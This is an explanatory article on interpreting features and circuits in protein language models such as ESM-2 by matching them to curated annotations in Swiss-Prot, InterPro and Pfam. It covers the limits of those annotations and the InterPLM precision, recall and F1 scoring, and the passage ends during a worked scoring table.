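# Checking interpretability findings in protein language models against curated protein annotations, and the limits of the check

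## Protein language models, their features and circuits, and the databases used to check them

A protein language model is a neural network that learns from the amino-acid sequences of proteins by predicting hidden amino acids or the next one in the chain. Although nobody gives the network facts about biology, its internal activity carries much information about how proteins fold and what they do. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, want to identify that information. They split the activity into pieces called features, find where along a protein each feature responds, and compare those places with databases in which biologists have recorded the functional parts of proteins. If a feature responds where a database records zinc binding, and almost nowhere else, the researchers name it after zinc binding. The match does not establish that the name is right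 or that the network uses the feature.

### ESM-2 and the sequences it learns from

Proteins are chains of amino acids. Twenty kinds are common and each has a one-letter code, so biologists write a protein as a string, usually a few hundred letters long. A residue is one amino acid at one position in the chain. Biologists number residues from the start, so D274 means an aspartate (letter D) at position 274, and D274N means a mutation that replaces it with asparagine (N). The chain folds, so two residues a hundred positions apart in the string may touch.

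A mutation that ruins an essential enzyme's active site tends to die out with the organisms that carry it, so the site looks much the same in very distant species. Residues that touch in the folded protein often change together as the protein evolves. A network trained to predict a missing residue from the others can use both patterns.

ESM-2, which researchers at Meta built, is the protein language model that turns up most often in this work. Lin, Akin and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model*, trained it on about 65 million distinct sequences with one exercise: hide a random 15% of the residues in a sequence and predict them from the rest. The quantity that training pushes down is

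L = − Σ log p(xᵢ | visible residues), summed over the hidden positions i,

where xᵢ is the true amino acid at position i and p is the probability that the network gives it. A hidden aspartate to which the network gives probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss. At 0.05, the probability a blind guess among twenty would give it, the same aspartate adds about 3.0.

ESM-2 comes in sizes from 8 million to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Lin and colleagues compare the sizes by perplexity, roughly the number of amino acids the model is choosing among at each position. Perplexity is 1 for perfect prediction and 20 for random guessing. The smallest model reaches 10.45 and the largest 6.37. Interpretability researchers mostly study the smallest. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, give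 limited computing power as their reason for doing so. A fair amount of what is known about the internals of protein language models therefore comes from the ESM-2 model that predicts residues worst, and it may not apply to the larger ones.

The small model has six layers. After each layer, every residue has a list of 320 numbers, its activations, which the next layer takes as input. The list for one residue depends on the whole sequence, so an aspartate in a kinase has different activations from an aspartate in a collagen. Larger models have longer lists. The 6-billion-parameter version of ESMC, the successor to ESM-2, has 2,560 numbers per residue. The research organisation Biohub (2026) released ESMC in May 2026 after training it on about 2.8 billion sequences.

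### Domains, motifs and the protein kinase

A domain is a stretch of a protein, often 50 to 300 residues, that recurs in many different proteins and usually folds as a unit. A motif is a much shorter pattern of a few residues tied to a function. To establish a motif by experiment, biologists must find regions of different proteins that do the same thing and then align them to identify the common pattern, as *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* describes. Motifs often occur inside domains, and the protein kinase domain, one of the best studied, contains several.

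A protein kinase is an enzyme that transfers a phosphate group from ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy, to a serine, threonine or tyrosine in another protein. The added phosphate can change where that protein goes, what it binds or whether it works, so cells use kinases as switches. *Defining the Active Conformation of Typical Protein Kinase Domains* counts 437 human catalytic protein kinases. They share a domain that folds into a small lobe and a larger one. *Structural Insights into Protein Regulation by Phosphorylation and Substrate Recognition* gives the domain's length as about 290 residues.

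ATP and two magnesium ions sit in the cleft between the two lobes. This cleft is the ATP-binding pocket, and residues from different parts of the sequence line it. The glycine-rich loop, near the start of the domain, has several glycines close together (GQGCFG in the human kinase Src). The loop touches ATP's phosphate groups, and *A critical evaluation of protein kinase regulation by activation loop autophosphorylation* (Reinhardt and Leonard, 2023) describes it as helping to hold the outermost phosphate in position for the transfer. A lysine a little further along the sequence also binds ATP.

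The HRD motif (histidine, arginine, aspartate) comes about a hundred residues later, in the catalytic loop. Its aspartate interacts directly with the hydroxyl group on the target protein that is about to receive the phosphate. The histidine forms a hydrogen bond near the DFG motif (aspartate, phenylalanine, glycine), which holds the magnesium ions. The arginine pairs with phosphorylated residues of the activation loop, a flexible segment that helps switch the kinase itself on.

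Biochemists know what these residues do partly from mutating them one at a time. In the kinase Akt1, which Reinhardt and Leonard use as their example, the mutation K179M removes the lysine that holds ATP, so ATP no longer binds. D292A, in the DFG motif, prevents both magnesium and ATP from binding. D274N changes the aspartate of the HRD motif to asparagine, which has almost the same shape, and stops catalysis. Reinhardt and Leonard recommend this last mutation as the best way to inactivate a kinase, because lysine mutants sometimes keep some activity and the other two mutations can destabilize the whole protein. A feature that responds at D274 can therefore be compared with firm experimental evidence, but most proteins have far less of it.

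### Sparse autoencoders and features

Few of the 320 activations (neurons) in each layer of the small ESM-2 correspond clearly to a biological concept such as zinc binding. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, compared individual neurons with recorded biological concepts and found at most 46 in any layer with a clear counterpart. The usual explanation is superposition: the network has many more things to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each one over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many unrelated things.

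A sparse autoencoder is a second, separate network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. If x is the list of 320 activations at one residue, then

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f₁₀₂₄₀(x)·d₁₀₂₄₀.

Each dᵢ is a dictionary entry, itself a list of 320 numbers and the same for every residue of every protein. Each fᵢ(x) is a number, zero or above, that gives the strength of that entry at this residue, and b is a constant offset. In the version that Setlur and colleagues use, the encoder computes all the strengths at once as f(x) = ReLU(Ex + b_E), where E is a learned matrix, b_E a learned offset, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The dictionary has 10,240 entries, 32 times the length of x. Such a large dictionary could reproduce x in endless ways, so training minimises the sum of two terms,

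‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + … + f₁₀₂₄₀).

x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, the second penalizes using many entries, and λ sets their relative weight.

A small example with invented numbers shows the trade. Take only the first three of the 320 activations at some residue, (0.9, −0.4, 1.3), and suppose that the other 317 come out exactly right. The offset is (0.1, 0, 0.2). Of the 10,240 entries, two are active: entry 12, whose numbers are (0.5, −0.2, 0.3), at strength 2, and entry 7,801, with (−0.4, 0.1, 1.0), at strength 0.5. The sum is

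(0.1, 0, 0.2) + 2·(0.5, −0.2, 0.3) + 0.5·(−0.4, 0.1, 1.0) = (0.9, −0.35, 1.3).

This reconstruction misses the middle activation by 0.05, a squared error of 0.0025. A third entry, (0, −1, 0) at strength 0.05, would correct it. But with λ at 0.1 (Simon and Zou tried values from 0.07 to 0.2), that entry adds a penalty of 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, twice the error it removes, so training leaves it inactive. The 320 numbers are now represented by two active entries and 10,238 zeros, with a small error.

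A feature, which some papers call a latent, is one entry of such a dictionary. It has a strength, called its activation, at each residue, and it fires at a residue when its activation there passes some threshold. The training objective uses no biological annotations, so at this stage a feature has only an index number, such as 7,801, and no description of what it represents.

The researcher's choices also affect what the features are. Biohub's autoencoders drop the sparsity penalty and keep only the k strongest entries at each residue, 64 out of 16,384 in the most fully documented version. According to Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview*, a small dictionary may produce one feature for every metal-binding site, while a larger one may split it into separate features for zinc fingers, iron-sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. So it makes little sense to ask how many features a protein language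 model "really" has, and a feature may look too broad or too narrow beside a database category because of the dictionary's size.

### Transcoders and circuits

An autoencoder describes a layer's activations but not how the layer computes them. To study the computation, researchers use a related model called a transcoder. Each layer of ESM-2 has an attention part, which moves information between residues, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the activations at each residue separately. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input through a small set of active features. Because every feature has a definite input and a definite effect on the output, researchers can trace influence from a feature in one layer to a feature in a later one.

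In *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026) predict each MLP's output from the features of that layer and all earlier layers. They argue that separate transcoders for each layer fail to capture computation that builds up across layers. In their test on protein families, the cross-layer version recovered about 89% of the original model's score, and the separate ones did much worse.

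A circuit is a set of features, and the links between them, that accounts for a given behaviour of the model. To find one, Tsui and colleagues start with a behaviour they can score, such as distinguishing members of a protein family from other proteins. They train a simple classifier on the final MLP output of ESM-2 and estimate how much each transcoder feature contributes to its predictions. They then add features in order of contribution until the set recovers at least 70% of the original score or no features remain. On average, about 150 features, under 1% of the total, retained 79% of the original score. Their examples include a circuit linked to kinase activity and a feature in the third layer that detects the HRD motif.

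This method uses ESM-2's own attention outputs throughout, so the circuits cover only the MLP side of the computation. The family labels that define the task come from database records, and Tsui and colleagues also use Swiss-Prot to interpret the features in a circuit, by looking for conserved motifs in the proteins that activate each feature most strongly.

### What the databases hold

An annotation is a database record that a protein, or a stretch of it, has a named property. The most important collection here is Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of the large protein database UniProtKB. Curators examine the sequences for each entry, correct errors and attach a table giving the positions of domains, active sites, binding sites and modified residues. InterPro combines several resources, including Pfam, which catalogues domains and families. CATH sorts domains by three-dimensional structure into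 a hierarchy, from broad classes down to groups with a common ancestor. Its companion Gene3D extends this classification to proteins with only a known sequence. These collections cover proteins unevenly.

Records apply either to a whole protein or to particular residues. A protein-level record might identify the protein as a kinase or a member of a certain family, while a residue-level record gives positions. The kinase domain rule in PROSITE, a database of sequence patterns that mark domains and functional sites, contains both. It assigns the whole protein keywords such as "Kinase" and "Transferase", and it marks the extent of the domain. Counting from the start of the domain, it labels positions 7 to 15 (the glycine-rich loop) and position 30 (a lysine) as binding ATP. It labels position 124 (the aspartate of the HRD motif) as the active site, with the note "Proton acceptor".

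Under the same rule, the histidine and arginine of HRD, and the DFG motif, are annotated only as part of the domain. A feature that fires on all three residues of HRD would therefore match one annotated active site and two residues that have only the domain label, even though this is the behavior a biologist would hope for.

To score features, researchers treat each category of annotation as a target concept. *RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model trained to fold proteins and reason about their function, compares features with 562 residue-level and 8,714 protein-level concepts drawn from Swiss-Prot. Protein-level concepts cannot distinguish a feature for the HRD motif from one for the glycine-rich loop, because both features fire in nearly every kinase and in few other proteins. Setlur and colleagues object to pipelines that rely on protein-level labels because features often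 respond to something much more local than the label.

### From a match to a claim about the model

Ordinary text has no equivalent of curated protein annotations. To interpret a feature in a text model, a researcher reads the passages that activate it most strongly and writes down what they seem to share, or has another language model do this. Simon and Zou write that an autoencoder's reconstruction quality is easy to measure, but that judging whether its features are interpretable remains subjective. Some researchers have avoided this problem by using models trained on chess or Othello, where the state of the board supplies a label for every move. Protein annotations offer something similar on a far larger scale. Biologists made them for their own purposes, mostly without language models in mind, and ESM-2 trained on sequences alone, so when a feature and a curator pick out the same residues,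 the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Simon and Zou caution that interpreting biological features is harder in one respect than interpreting text or image features, because it takes expert knowledge.

When a feature fires where a database records X, the usual reasoning is that the feature represents X, and therefore that the model uses X. People often treat these two steps as one.

A feature that fires on the aspartate of the HRD motif in many kinases may represent the catalytic site, the sequence HRD wherever it occurs, or membership of the kinase family, with activation that merely peaks at this position. If all amino acids were equally common, HRD would occur by chance about once in 8,000 positions, or roughly two thousand times in 50,000 proteins of some 350 residues each. Testing the feature on other proteins that contain HRD by chance, and on kinases in which the motif has mutated,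 can distinguish these interpretations, whereas testing it only on kinases with an intact motif cannot.

Even if the feature does represent the catalytic site, the model may not use it. The autoencoder is trained separately to reconstruct the model's activations, and it can pick up information that later layers ignore. As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2, which destroys whatever it had learned, and trained autoencoders on the shuffled model. None of the features matched the Swiss-Prot biological concepts, which is good evidence that the matches in the real model come from training. But hundreds of features still tracked individual amino acid types. The activations carried the identity of the input residue, and the autoencoders found it even though the network could do nothing sensible with it. To show that the model uses a feature, researchers need a causal test, which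 changes the feature's activation and measures the effect on the model's output. *RumiFold* makes this distinction and calls its own labels descriptions, not causal tests.

It is easy to mistake a feature's label for evidence of a mechanism. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) predict what reaction an enzyme catalyses from the features that fire on it, and explain the predictions using descriptions of those features written by a language model. For hydrolases, enzymes that split bonds with water, the description of the most informative feature mentions the geometry of a catalytic triad, and Hu and colleagues present this as a mechanistic reason for the prediction. They measured a statistical association between the feature and the enzyme class, which is enough to make the feature useful to their classifier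 but is weak evidence of what ESMC does with it.

A feature that matches nothing in the databases could be noise, a discovery, or a response to something the databases record incompletely or too coarsely. Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of the features that Simon and Zou extracted. They suggest that unmatched features which fire consistently across a protein family could point to motifs that biologists have not recognised. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025) likewise proposes that features which help to predict a protein's properties but have no known function may reflect unknown mechanisms. These explanations will sometimes be right, but a feature can also go unmatched because nobody entered a familiar property for that protein, or because the record covers a whole domain and the feature covers only two of its residues. A missing match is somewhat informative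 in a human kinase where curators have marked the loop, the lysine and the aspartate. In a protein that has no record beyond its sequence, every feature that fires goes unmatched, whatever it responds to.

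## How annotations are made and what they leave out

How strongly a match supports a finding depends on how the annotation was made. Two enzymes can have the same Swiss-Prot annotation marking an aspartate as the active site. In one, a biochemist may have mutated the residue and seen catalysis stop, while nobody has ever purified the other.

### From an experiment to a line in Swiss-Prot

The D274N mutation in the HRD motif inactivates Akt1. A curator who reads the paper reporting this can record the mutation and its effect, mark residue 274 as the active site, and cite the paper for each annotation. Curators also infer annotations themselves, for instance from a crystal structure with an aspartate where the active site should be. For a close relative of Akt1 that nobody has tested, a curator may copy the active site annotation from Akt1 because the two sequences are so similar.

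UniProt marks these differences with evidence codes from the Evidence and Conclusion Ontology (ECO), a shared vocabulary. Five of these codes matter most for positions in a protein.

| Code | What the line rests on |
|---|---|
| ECO:0000269 | a published experiment that a curator has read |
| ECO:0000305 | a curator's own inference |
| ECO:0000250 | similarity to another protein |
| ECO:0000255 | a match to a sequence model such as a PROSITE profile, accepted by a curator |
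| ECO:0000256 | a match to a sequence model, added by a program alone |

For a kinase that nobody has studied, the PROSITE rule can supply all of the annotation lines. A program aligns the new sequence with the kinase profile, a table of how common each amino acid is at each position of the domain, and transfers the rule's labels through the alignment. In Akt1, position 30 of the profile aligns with K179, the lysine that holds ATP. Counting from there to position 124 would end at residue 273, one short of the catalytic aspartate, because Akt1 has an extra residue in between. The alignment accounts for the extra residue and puts the "proton acceptor" label on D274. The same procedure labels an untested fungal kinase, and only the evidence code distinguishes its labels from those of a tested kinase.

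Records that rest on experiments with the protein itself are hard to count, but the totals in Expasy's *UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot protein knowledgebase release 2026_04 statistics* (2026) allow a rough estimate. Of the 576,073 entries, 22,208 have a mutagenesis result and 39,891 link to an experimental structure, so at most 62,099 have either. But 108,030 entries have an active site and 226,887 have a binding site. Therefore, at least 42% of the entries with an active site and 72% of those with a binding site have neither. The real shares must be higher, because many well-studied proteins have both. The estimate is rough because some sites have other experimental support, such as chemical labelling of the residue.

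In the same release, two thirds of Swiss-Prot entries have the status "inferred from homology". This status describes the evidence that the protein exists, not how well its function is understood.

### How InterPro combines its member databases

InterPro's 13 member databases supply signatures, which are predictive models that recognise a family, a domain or a site in a sequence. Blum, Andreeva and colleagues (2024), in *InterPro*, describe how curators check each new signature for false positives against the current UniProtKB sequences. Curators then group signatures that represent the same thing under a single entry, as they do with the Pfam, PROSITE and SMART signatures for the protein kinase domain. Matching a feature to the kinase domain in all three databases is therefore close to repeating one test three times.

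Curators also give each entry a name, a description and terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary of protein functions. The terms apply to every protein that matches the entry. This saves a lot of work, but proteins that have lost their family's usual function are still annotated with it.

In InterPro version 101, 69% of the 84,588 signatures belonged to one of 45,899 InterPro entries. The share was 96% for Pfam but only 43% for CATH-Gene3D, so a researcher who scores features against InterPro entries alone leaves out more than half of CATH-Gene3D's structural signatures. Between versions 99 and 101, InterPro added 3,887 entries with names and descriptions generated by a language model, mostly for PANTHER families. The InterPro team had developed the method with GPT-4, giving it the Swiss-Prot text on proteins in a family and asking for a summary that also drew on the model's own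 knowledge. The website marks these entries as AI-generated and unreviewed, but a researcher who copies their labels into a feature-scoring pipeline can easily lose the mark.

The results then return to UniProt. According to *UniProt* (The UniProt Consortium, 2024), the database's automatic systems use InterPro's groupings to transfer names, catalytic activities and other properties to proteins that nobody has studied. One of these systems gained 9,141 new rules from PANTHER signatures, and the rules produced about 120 million predictions for more than 20 million proteins. That is an average of around 13,000 predictions per rule, so an error in one rule can spread widely.

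### How much has a record

DDBJ's *UniProt Release 2026_01* (2026) lists 574,627 reviewed entries and 202,556,314 unreviewed ones, so about one entry in 350 is reviewed. The unreviewed part held some 245 million entries in 2024. It shrank because UniProt now keeps unreviewed sequences mostly from reference proteomes, the protein sets of genomes chosen to represent a group of similar ones (UniProt, 2025).

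The reviewed part grows slowly, but its annotations change often. According to Expasy, curators added 332 sequences between the last two releases, while the annotations of 506,048 existing entries changed. EMBL-EBI's *Release notes* (2026) also list 2,835 new InterPro entries in the June version. Two groups that score the same features against different releases may therefore get different answers, and a feature with no match in one release may have one in the next.

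In the November 2026 release, 97.3% of reviewed proteins had an InterPro match. For unreviewed proteins, the share was 81.8% in version 101. A protein is included in these figures if any stretch of it matches. By residue, InterPro entries covered 74% of UniProtKB. *The Pfam protein families database* (Paysan-Lafosse, Andreeva and colleagues, 2024) reports that Pfam alone matched 76.3% of the sequences in the reference proteomes but covered only 48.8% of the residues. A protein that counts as covered may therefore have long stretches with no annotation for a model feature to match.

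Annotation coverage can fall even as curators add families. Pfam grew by 3,720 families over four releases, but its residue coverage fell by half a percentage point because the reference proteomes grew from 47 million sequences to 81 million. Paysan-Lafosse and colleagues suspect that the many new eukaryotic proteomes, which have lower residue coverage, are responsible. *The InterPro protein families and domains database* gives the share of residues with no annotation of any kind in InterPro as 6.4% in 2020. Four years later, it was about 10%.

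A match can also carry very little information. Pfam includes many domains of unknown function (DUFs), families that curators recognise by their shared sequence without knowing what they do. Release 35.0 had 4,795 of them, about 24% of all families, according to *Genome-Wide Characterization, Stress-Responsive Expression, and QTLome Integration of the DUF1645 Gene Family*. The share is higher among newly discovered families. Of the 146 that Pfam's curators and a group in Basel found by searching AlphaFold's predicted structures, 133 were of unknown function.

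Annotations sometimes lag behind published research. PaperBLAST's *DUFs with Characterized Representatives* (2022) lists 565 Pfam families that are labelled as having unknown function but contain at least one protein whose function is known. The first is a short region of huntingtin, the protein behind Huntington's disease, which has 900 papers.

Metagenomic sequences, which researchers read directly from soil, seawater or the gut without growing the organisms, are annotated even more sparsely. Pfam's curators grouped them with UniProtKB's sequences into about 435 million clusters, kept the clusters that contained sequences from both sources and had no Pfam family, and generated 10,000 candidate families. They had turned 710 of these candidates into Pfam families by release 37. A family found only in metagenomes therefore could not enter Pfam this way.

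Annotations have gaps even where the protein has a clear shape. According to *ECOD*, which classifies domains in AlphaFold's predicted structures of Swiss-Prot proteins, about 6% of the well-defined domains match no Pfam family. In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) used features of a protein language model to identify at least 491 missing CATH annotations.

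### Domains against signalling sites

Kinase domains are among the best-annotated features in biology. A profile can combine weak evidence from all of the domain's roughly 290 residues, so programs find the domain reliably even in distant species. Short functional sites provide far less evidence to combine. The share of Swiss-Prot entries with each kind of annotation, calculated from Expasy's counts, falls steeply from whole families to single sites.

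| Kind of record | Entries with at least one | Share of Swiss-Prot |
|---|---|---|
| Any InterPro match | 560,452 | 97.3% |
| Binding site | 226,887 | 39.4% |
| Active site | 108,030 | 18.8% |
| Modified residue | 75,485 | 13.1% |
| Short sequence motif | 32,180 | 5.6% |
| Mutagenesis result | 22,208 | 3.9% |
| Link to the ELM resource | 1,815 | 0.3% |

A low share of proteins with an annotated active site can be correct, since a structural protein has no active site to record. Missing records are easier to see for metal binding. The UniProt Consortium reports that about 17% of curated proteins and 3% of unreviewed ones have annotated metal-binding residues. Curated proteins are not a random sample, so some of the difference may be real, but surely more than 3% of unreviewed proteins bind metals. UniProt invited machine-learning groups to predict the missing sites, and every submission had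 many false positives.

Phosphorylation records are also incomplete because the kinase is unknown for most known sites in human proteins. Mass spectrometry can detect the phosphate on a serine without showing which kinase added it. A feature that responds to the targets of one kinase therefore has few annotated examples to match, and many of the other sites it fires on may be real targets whose kinase nobody has identified.

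The ELM (Eukaryotic Linear Motif) resource collects short linear motifs, through which proteins bind one another or attract enzymes. The 1,815 Swiss-Prot entries linked to ELM include at most 0.9% of Swiss-Prot's eukaryotic proteins. Signalling proteins depend heavily on such motifs, so the share is small mostly because motifs are hard to establish. They often lie in flexible, fast-evolving stretches of the chain, and a biologist has to show for each protein that the motif works.

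### How often a pattern turns up by chance

It is tempting to fill these gaps by searching for the pattern. Two large groups of kinases, the cyclin-dependent kinases and the MAP kinases, phosphorylate a serine or threonine that has a proline right after it. In Swiss-Prot, serine makes up 6.66% of residues, threonine 5.36% and proline 4.75%. If residues followed one another at random, the pattern would start at a given position with probability

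(0.0666 + 0.0536) × 0.0475 ≈ 0.0057,

or about once in 175 residues. The average Swiss-Prot protein has 363 residues and so contains about two such pairs by chance, and roughly seven proteins in eight contain at least one. All of Swiss-Prot, with 209 million residues, should hold about 1.2 million. Its modified residues of every kind, including those that carry something other than phosphate, number 269,908. Most Swiss-Prot entries come from bacteria, which lack these kinases, so a large part of the 1.2 million can have nothing to do with them.

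Cyclin-dependent kinases prefer a longer pattern, with a lysine or arginine two places after the proline. Requiring this pattern cuts the chance rate to about once in 1,550 residues, but one average-length protein in five would still contain it at random. It also misses real sites, because the same kinases accept the short form. The HRD motif is much more reliable. At Swiss-Prot's amino acid frequencies, it arises by chance only about once in 14,600 positions, and in a kinase it sits at a predictable place inside a domain that can be confirmed from the rest of the sequence.

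A feature that fires on every serine-proline pair detects a pair of letters in the sequence. Some of those pairs will match recorded phosphorylation sites, as they would in a plain text search. To establish that the feature represents the phosphorylation site itself, a researcher has to show that it fires more strongly on pairs recorded as phosphorylated than on the rest, which include an unknown number of real sites that nobody has recorded.

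### Kinase domains that do not work as kinases

A domain record means that a stretch of sequence resembles a family. The arithmetic of a profile explains why this is weak evidence of activity. Leaving aside insertions and deletions, the score of a sequence is

S = Σ log₂( eᵢ(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ) ), summed over the positions i of the domain,

where xᵢ is the amino acid at position i, eᵢ is its frequency there in the family, and q its frequency in proteins generally. Suppose that 98% of kinases have aspartate at the catalytic position and 0.2% have asparagine. Aspartate makes up 5.46% of all residues, so it contributes log₂(0.98/0.0546), about +4.2 bits. Asparagine, at 4.06%, contributes about −4.3. The mutation that stops catalysis costs the protein 8.5 bits. If the whole domain scores 250 bits, the mutant still scores over 240 and keeps its kinase domain record.

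Proteins that have kept an enzyme's fold but lost its activity are called pseudoenzymes, and many of them regulate other proteins. Those in the kinase family are called pseudokinases. Mungall and Joachimiak (2026), in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, cite two estimates of the share of proteins in enzyme families that are pseudoenzymes, 5 to 10% and 10 to 15%. They found 688 Swiss-Prot entries with "inactive" in a protein name, 107 of them in the protein kinase superfamily.

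The kinase WNK1, by contrast, is active even though it lacks the ATP-binding lysine at position 30 of the PROSITE rule. A different lysine, Lys233 in the region of the glycine-rich loop, binds ATP instead. Anyone who checked only the usual position would conclude that WNK1 is inactive. A feature that fires on Lys233 in WNK1 and on the usual lysine in other kinases would be good evidence that the model represents the residue's role as well as its place in the domain. But a comparison with standard labels would count the firing on Lys233 as an error if the label depends on the usual position.

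Intact motifs don't guarantee kinase activity either. The worm protein kin-32 has the glycine-rich loop, the lysine, and the HRD and DFG motifs, but Swiss-Prot names it an inactive tyrosine kinase because researchers who produced it in mouse cells could measure no activity. They noted that it lacks a tyrosine that its mammalian relative phosphorylates on itself. The "inactive" label rests on that one assay in foreign cells, and the researchers allowed that kin-32 might be active in the worm. A feature could match the kinase domain annotation on kin-32 perfectly even though the protein has no demonstrated kinase activity.

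### Errors in the records

Mungall and Joachimiak found errors in their answer key while testing whether general-purpose language models can annotate proteins. They had drawn 20 proteins that have the kinase fold and the word "inactive" in their Swiss-Prot names. They checked three of these names, those of RLK902, RKL1 and kin-32, against the literature, and published assays contradict the first two. The kinase domains of RLK902 and RKL1, both plant proteins, phosphorylate themselves in a test tube, and the biochemists who did the work called both functional kinases. The Swiss-Prot entry for RLK902 includes this result beside the prediction that the domain is inactive. One test-tube assay does not settle what a protein does in a living plant, but "inactive" in the name is doubtful as ground truth for at least two of the 20 proteins.

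They also found problems with annotated positions. Their test included 20 non-kinase enzymes with active sites listed in Swiss-Prot. For the bacterial enzyme YrfG, Swiss-Prot lists aspartate 9. Seven related enzymes have experimentally supported active sites, and all seven sites align with aspartate 16 of YrfG instead. In structural models, aspartate 16 is about 3 Å from the magnesium ion, while aspartate 9 is more than 20 Å away. For the yeast enzyme ENV9, Swiss-Prot lists serine 172, but the adjacent serine 173 appears more likely on the evidence. A curator had inferred the ENV9 site from that of another enzyme, which had itself been inferred from a crystal structure.

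Both records carried the similarity code. Mungall and Joachimiak noticed them only because the language models disagreed with Swiss-Prot, and they did not examine any others closely, so two in twenty is not an estimate of the error rate. Someone scoring a feature that fires on the correct serine in ENV9 would find that it misses the recorded site by one residue.

Unreviewed entries contain cruder mistakes. In a set of 60 such proteins, Mungall and Joachimiak found "Glycerol dehydrogenase" used as the name of a small membrane protein of 128 residues, and "Methylthioribose kinase" as the name of a member of an uncharacterised family. The people who submitted the sequences had supplied both names. Names like these are part of the evidence when an interpretability researcher, or a language model that writes feature descriptions, reads the names of the proteins on which a feature fires most strongly.

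### Labels and models that learn from the same sequences

Even a correct label may add less information than it seems to. To build a Pfam family, curators align a representative set of sequences, called the seed, and compute a profile from the alignment. They then search the UniProtKB reference proteomes with the profile and admit every stretch that scores above a threshold they set for that family. A Pfam label therefore reflects which amino acids recur at which positions in related proteins.

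ESM-2 learned much the same thing. Setlur and colleagues mention that its training sequences came from UniRef50, which UniProt makes by clustering its own sequences. The frequencies eᵢ in the kinase profile are a good summary of the information the model needs to predict a hidden residue in a kinase. The lysine that holds ATP is conserved in the alignment, so the PROSITE rule can label it in a kinase that nobody has studied. The same conservation lets ESM-2 predict the lysine, and an autoencoder may represent the basis for that prediction as a feature. A match between the feature and the label is therefore a match between two summaries of the same sequence evidence.

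A match between a feature and ATP-binding labels in kinases still gives strong support to the claim that the feature marks a conserved position in the kinase domain. It adds little support for the stronger claim that the feature represents ATP binding, because experiments established ATP binding in a few kinases and the rest were labelled by sequence similarity. A feature that responded to conservation alone would match those labels too.

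The overlap is growing as databases add predictions from neural networks. Pfam-N, a network that Google DeepMind researchers developed with the Pfam team, was trained on existing family matches and has labelled 22.8 million sequences that had no Pfam annotation. InterPro displays such predictions next to the ordinary matches and marks them with a sparkle icon, as its *Protein sequence viewer* explains. ProtNLM, a language model that has named more than 28 million previously uncharacterised proteins in UniProt, was trained by Google researchers first on UniRef50 and then on sequences with Pfam labels. Checking ESM-2's features against ProtNLM's names therefore compares two language models that were both trained on UniRef50.

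Protein structures provide a partly independent check, but most of them are also predictions. Expasy's release links 97% of Swiss-Prot entries to an AlphaFold model and 7% to an experimental structure. AlphaFold relies on alignments of related sequences, so labels from its models depend on some of the same evidence.

Some records come from laboratory experiments, which is the best answer to the independence problem. The D274N result in Akt1, for example, does not depend on an alignment. If a feature matches lines with the experimental code as well as it matches the rest, conservation is no longer the only link between the label and the biology. Negative results help even more, because they can separate conservation from function. Swiss-Prot's mutagenesis lines include changes that had little or no effect. Where a conserved residue tolerates mutation, a feature for conservation should fire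 and a feature for catalysis should not.

Mutagenesis results exist for fewer than 4% of entries, so a researcher who keeps only labels backed by mutagenesis has few for most categories. Biochemists also use alignments to help choose which residues to mutate, since a residue conserved in every relative is the obvious one to change. Their experiments can therefore show which conserved positions matter, but they rarely test functional residues that are not conserved.

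## Scoring the agreement between a feature and an annotation

Even when the annotations are correct, a researcher must decide how closely a feature has to match an annotation before naming the feature after it. Exact agreement is rare. A feature that activates on two residues of every kinase domain, and nowhere else, clearly distinguishes kinase domains, but it misses nearly 290 of the residues that Swiss-Prot labels in each one. Simon and Zou developed a way to score such cases in *InterPLM*, and later work has drawn on it.

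### The InterPLM procedure

Simon and Zou randomly drew 50,000 proteins shorter than 1,024 residues from Swiss-Prot. They used half of them, the validation set, to make choices and the other half, the test set, to report results. They turned the annotations into residue labels, so that each residue either has a concept, such as "Protein kinase", or does not. They also recorded which labelled residues belong to the same annotated stretch. For scoring, each stretch counts as one domain, even if it is a motif or a signal peptide. They kept the 433 concepts that had more than 10 domains or more than 1,500 residues in the validation set.

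Simon and Zou next put all features on the same scale. For each feature, they found the highest activation m across the 50,000 proteins, then divided the encoder weights by m and multiplied the dictionary entry by m. This left the reconstruction unchanged and made every feature's activations run from 0 to 1. A single unusual protein can distort this scale. If a feature reaches 10 in one protein and peaks at about 1.2 in all the others, its usual peaks become about 0.12.

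A feature counts as firing at a residue if its scaled activation exceeds a threshold. Simon and Zou tried five thresholds (0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8) and computed three numbers for each:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives), counted in residues

recall = domains with at least one true positive / all domains with the concept

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

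A true positive is a residue where the feature fires and the label is present. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. For example, a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 give an F1 of 0.18, while their arithmetic mean is 0.55.

Here is the calculation for an invented feature and a validation set with 100 kinase domains.

| Threshold | Residues where it fires | Of these, in kinase domains | Domains hit | Precision | Recall | F1 |
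|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 120 | 95 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| 0.15 | 200 | 110 | 90 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 92 | 80 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 70 | 68 | 62 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 30 | 28 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

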